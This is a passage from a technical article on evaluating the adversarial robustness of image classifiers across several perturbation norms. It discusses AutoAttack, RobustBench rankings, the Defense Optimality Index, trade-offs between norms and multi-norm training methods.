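| Adversarial training | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Wong and Kolter's certified training | 57 | 43 | 27 |
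| MMR with adversarial training | 58 | 37 | 16 |
| MMR-Universal | 46 | 26 | 9 |

Adversarial training ranks first of the five methods at 1/255 but fourth at 8/255, possibly because training focuses on a particular budget. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves of networks trained with MMR and adversarial attacks bend near the l∞ budget used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest that the method may have moved the boundary only just beyond that budget.

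When the same CIFAR-10 networks were measured in both l2 and l∞, their robustness curves looked broadly similar in the two norms. The network trained with MMR and adversarial attacks for l∞ did better in both than its counterpart trained for l2. But at the usual budgets for these small networks, the ranking could still depend on the norm. The l2-trained network was more robust than MMR-Universal at an l∞ budget of 2/255 but less robust at an l2 budget of 0.1.

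Despite these problems, 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The standard test is AutoAttack, which Scionis and colleagues describe as the de facto standard for robustness benchmarks. It runs four attacks in sequence at a fixed budget:

- APGD, an adaptive form of projected gradient descent, with the cross-entropy loss;
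- APGD with a loss based on differences between the class scores;
- FAB, the minimum-norm attack described earlier;
- Square, which searches without using gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so laboratories can compare their results directly.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) uses AutoAttack to rank published defences. Its main CIFAR-10 tables use an l∞ budget of 8/255 and an l2 budget of 0.5. The benchmark accepts only networks that generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and don't run an optimisation to make a prediction. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network more robust. The benchmark also accepts results from other attacks that find a lower accuracy than AutoAttack.

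In May 2026, its tables of downloadable models had these leaders on CIFAR-10. The full leaderboard includes a few more models.

| Norm and budget | Leading entry | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| l2, 0.5 | Wang and colleagues, February 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |

In late 2020, models from Gowal and colleagues led the l∞ and l2 tables on RobustBench, with robust accuracies of 65.87% and 80.53%. The two perturbation budgets differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't mean that networks are naturally more robust in l2.

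Each table ranks networks trained for the norm it tests. Both include networks from Wang and colleagues, but these were trained separately. The tables therefore show how well researchers can defend against l∞ or l2 perturbations, but not how a network trained for one performs against the other. They include no l1 ranking, and the ImageNet ranking for adversarial perturbations covers only l∞.

### A score that covers every budget

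Scionis and colleagues tested 30 published defences in l0, l1, l2 and l∞, including norms the defences weren't trained for. They used 1,000 images for each network and norm. Their test combines minimum-norm attacks into an ensemble, so one run gives the whole robustness curve.

A greedy algorithm builds the ensembles. At each stage, it gives more computation to the attack that most improves the results per additional query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. It produces three ensembles for each norm, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the next smaller one.

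To rank defences without choosing a budget, the researchers imagine an ideal defence that has, for each image, the largest distance achieved by any real defence. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is then

DOI = (area under the defence's robustness curve) / (area under the ideal defence's curve).

The area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance over all images, with misclassified images counted as zero. The DOI is therefore a ratio of mean distances. In the two-pixel example, A's DOI is 100% in l∞, 90% in l2 and 67% in l1, while B's is 75%, 96% and 100%. B has the higher DOI in l2, where the curves cross.

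The next table gives the DOI of five CIFAR-10 defences with the largest ensemble, in per cent. The first four lead in l0, l1, l2 and l∞, and each was trained in the norm in which it leads.

| Defence | Training norm | l0 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong, TRADES version | l0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| Jiang | l1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| Rade, l2 version | l2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
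| Gowal, larger l∞ leader | l∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
| Maini | l1, l2 and l∞ | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |

The classifier that ranks first in l∞ ranks 14th of 20 in l1 and 16th in l2. Maini's network, trained on three norms, ranks second in l0 and third in l1 but only 15th in l∞.

These DOI scores are based on the mean distance over all images, not on robust accuracy. Gowal's network leads the ranking because its mean distance is the largest. At the customary l∞ budget of 8/255, it ranks third in robust accuracy with 66.7%, behind networks by Cui (67.9%) and Wang (67.8%).

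The DOI doesn't require choosing one budget, but it weights some budgets more than others. A few images with very large distances can raise a network's mean, even if nobody would test perturbations that large because they might change what the image shows. The score also depends on which other defences are in the comparison. It is most useful alongside the curve.

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets. In l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places as the budget changed. For example, Wang's l∞-trained network beats Maini's by 70.3% to 58.9% at an l2 budget of 0.5, but their curves cross at a larger budget, and Maini's has the slightly higher DOI. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places in l∞. Ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy are, and small differences can cause large moves when many networks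 have similar accuracy.

The norm affects the ranking less on ImageNet, where all ten networks were trained in l∞. The same five networks have the highest DOI in l0, l1 and l2, and four of them are also in the top five in l∞. Different training norms therefore probably cause much of the change in ranking on CIFAR-10, but not all of it. The ranking also changes among the twelve CIFAR-10 networks trained only in l∞, where Gowal's falls from first in l∞ to eighth in l1.

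### Weak models and weak attacks

A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. This risk differs between norms because researchers have spent more effort on attacks for some norms than for others.

Scionis and colleagues compared whole robustness curves from their ensembles with AutoAttack's on 13 defences that they had not used to build the ensembles. The table shows on how many defences each ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, as measured by AttackBench's optimality score.

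| Norm | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| l∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Between the smallest and largest ensembles, the mean optimality score rose by 1.12 percentage points in l1, 0.73 in l2 and 0.28 in l∞. A short attack therefore gives less reliable results in l1 than in l∞.

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. This approximation may affect close comparisons. At the customary budgets, where AutoAttack needs no approximation, the largest ensemble matched or beat it on all 13 defences in l2, 10 of 13 in l1 and 5 of 13 in l∞. Robust accuracy under the ensemble averaged 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack in l2 and 0.6 points lower in l1, but 0.2 points higher in l∞.

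The largest l2 gap between AutoAttack and the ensemble was on an ImageNet network by Rodriguez-Munoz. The network's robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack but 15.5% under the ensemble, so AutoAttack overestimated its robustness by at least 4.8 points.

These errors are much smaller than the differences between norms. Rade's l∞-trained network has a robust accuracy of 57.4% in l∞ and 4.4% in l1 at the usual budgets. The smallest l1 ensemble gave 7.0% and AutoAttack gave 5.3%, so the choice of attack changed the l1 result by less than three points. A low robust accuracy is also reliable evidence of weakness at that budget, because the attack has found the adversarial examples.

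Extra queries can only lower a curve, and Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. If a new network's curve from the smallest ensemble lies below an established network's curve from the largest, further queries to the new network can't reverse the order. In l∞, Maini's curve at 4,000 queries lies below Gowal's at 12,000. This settles the ranking under these ensembles, but a better attack could still lower Gowal's curve. The pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, so it may overestimate the robustness of networks that mask their gradients.

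### How training in one norm affects the others

The norm inequalities set a minimum on how much protection carries over from one norm to another. Suppose a network resists every perturbation within the customary CIFAR-10 budget for one norm. For each other norm, the table gives the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the protected region, as a share of the customary budget in that norm.

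| Guaranteed budget | l1 budget covered | l2 budget covered | l∞ budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1, 12 | 100% | 43% | 12% |
| l2, 0.5 | 4% | 100% | 29% |
| l∞, 8/255 | 0.3% | 6% | 100% |

Robustness in l∞ guarantees almost nothing in l1, since an l1 attacker can make large changes to a few entries. Actual networks may do much better than these guarantees. The next table gives robust accuracy (in per cent) at the usual budgets, using the largest ensembles of Scionis and colleagues.

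| Network | Training norm | l1 | l2 | l∞ | Upper limit for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang | l1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Rade | l2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 | 43.6 |
| Rade | l∞ | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 | 4.4 |
| Gowal | l∞ | 7.8 | 62.7 | 66.7 | 7.8 |
| Maini | l1, l2 and l∞ | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

Rade's two networks are the closest to a controlled comparison, because both are ResNet-18s from the same paper, although their extra training data may differ. The network trained in l2 is 13.4 points less accurate against l∞ perturbations than the one trained in l∞, but 39.2 points more accurate against l1 perturbations. Training in l2 therefore gives more balanced protection, as the norm inequalities would suggest.

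The last column gives the lowest accuracy in each row. Union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under perturbations in all three norms, can't exceed this value, because each of those images also counts towards the accuracy in every single norm. It may be much lower, because different images can fail in different norms. The table therefore doesn't show that Rade's l2 network has a higher union accuracy than Maini's.

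Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, point out that broad trends in robustness appear in both l2 and l∞ because of the inequalities relating the two norms. They study networks in which a few neurons or directions dominate, which makes the networks easier to compress but more vulnerable in both norms. Classifiers can still rank differently in the two norms, since the inequalities allow a perturbation's l2 norm to be up to 55 times its l∞ norm on CIFAR-10 images.

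### Why robustness in two norms can conflict

The concern that making a classifier more robust in one norm may make it less robust in another goes back at least to 2019, when Tramèr and Boneh published *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. An example with 101 pixels shows how this can happen.

An image of the first class has one pixel at 0.9 and 100 pixels at 0.52. An image of the second class has that pixel at 0.1 and the other 100 at 0.48. The perturbation budgets are 0.03 in l∞ and 1.8 in l1.

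A classifier that uses only the first pixel has a distance of 0.4 in both norms, so it passes the l∞ test and fails the l1 test. A classifier that uses the sum of the other 100 pixels has an l1 distance of 2 and an l∞ distance of 0.02, so it passes the l1 test and fails the l∞ test.

No classifier can pass both tests on both images. An image with the first pixel at 0.87 and the others at 0.49 differs from the first image by 0.03 in every pixel, so it is within the l∞ budget. It differs from the second image by 0.77 in one pixel and 0.01 in each of the other 100, so its l1 distance of 1.77 is within the l1 budget. A classifier that passed both tests would have to assign this image to both classes.

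This strict conflict doesn't occur at the usual budgets in the CIFAR-10 sample that Risse and colleagues measured. The closest images of different classes are 130.77 apart in l1. An l∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an l1 length of at most 96.4, and adding the l1 budget of 12 gives 108.4, so the l∞ region around one image can't overlap the l1 region around an image of another class. The same check rules out overlaps between the other pairs of regions.

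Some classifier could therefore be robust in all three norms on that sample. That classifier might be too complicated to learn, or it might fail on new images. But the losses from training in several norms come at least partly from the limits of current data, networks and training methods, rather than from an unavoidable conflict between the budgets.

### Training for several norms at once

The simplest way to train for robustness in several norms is to attack every training image in each norm and average the losses. With three norms, this takes about three times as much attack computation as training in one. *Generalist++* (2025) compares its own method with this approach and with Multi Steepest Descent (MSD), Extreme-norm Adversarial Training and RAMP. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a procedure that takes less computation. It draws one norm for each small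 batch of images, so training covers every norm but each batch needs only one attack.

*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks, with a router that sets the combination for each image. The experts come from points along a curve between trained networks in weight space. The table compares its union accuracy in l1, l2 and l∞ with that of two baselines, ERMC and MSD.

| Dataset | MSD | ERMC | Robust CurveMoE |
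|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.21% | 15.86% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100 | 35.84% | 37.52% | 39.65% |

On CIFAR-100, the new method's l1 accuracy was 28.40%, about ten points above its union accuracy, so many images it classified correctly under l1 attacks were misclassified under l2 or l∞ attacks. The paper reports higher accuracy than both baselines in every norm, so the method improved union accuracy over the baselines without lowering accuracy in any one norm. Attacks designed for this type of network would be a useful further test, because routing can make gradients less informative.

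*S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the weights to an earlier multi-norm training method by Jiang and Singh. It reports state-of-the-art union accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at two sets of perturbation budgets. Both sets allow 12 in l1. The first allows 0.5 in l2 and 2/255 in l∞, and the second allows 1.5 and 8/255. Results from the two sets aren't comparable, because the second allows perturbations three times as large in l2 and four times as large in l∞.

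Papers also define "union" differently. *Robust CurveMoE* and *S2O* count images that withstand attacks in every norm, whereas *Generalist++* averages the accuracies in l2 and l∞. An average can hide a severe weakness in one norm. Rade's l∞-trained network averages 61.4% over l2 and l∞, and 42.4% when l1 is included, but at most 4.4% of images can withstand attacks in all three.

### Reporting one norm or several

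The main argument for using one norm is that it makes results comparable. Croce and colleagues created their benchmark because evaluation errors often lead researchers to overestimate robustness. A fixed norm, budget and attack let readers compare thousands of papers and leave developers less freedom to choose a favourable test. A single norm is also enough when the application determines what an attacker can change. For example, if an attacker can alter each pixel only slightly, an l∞ test may cover the relevant changes.

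AutoAttack takes the most computation on robust networks because it skips its remaining attacks on an image once one has succeeded. For Rade's l2 network, it used an average of 7,566 queries per image in l2, 4,362 in l1 and 4,415 in l∞, so testing all three norms took a little over twice as many queries as testing l2 alone. The largest ensembles of Scionis and colleagues allow up to 36,000 queries per image across those norms, although they return complete curves.

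However, an l∞ result can hide a nearly total failure in l1. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, for ten models from RobustBench, robustness was on average 23.5 percentage points lower in the worst norm than in l∞, while robustness averaged over norms was only 12.3 points lower than in l∞. It also found that l∞-trained models were consistently weakest against l1 attacks.

The norm in which a network looks weakest also depends on the budgets. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, every l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network with any measurable robustness had its lowest accuracy in l1. On ImageNet, with budgets of 40 in l1, 3.0 in l2 and 4/255 in l∞, all ten l∞-trained networks had their lowest accuracy in l2. Anyone describing a network as "weak in l1" therefore needs to give the budget, and preferably a comparison with other networks at that budget.

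Union accuracy also depends on the budgets. If one budget is much harder than the others, union accuracy mostly measures robustness in that norm. Evaluations in several norms should therefore report the accuracy in each norm, the union accuracy and the budgets, and plot accuracy against budget where the ranking changes with the budget. When computation is limited, testing an l∞-trained network in l1 will probably reveal more than running another l∞ attack, because the l∞ attacks in these tests already give nearly the same results.
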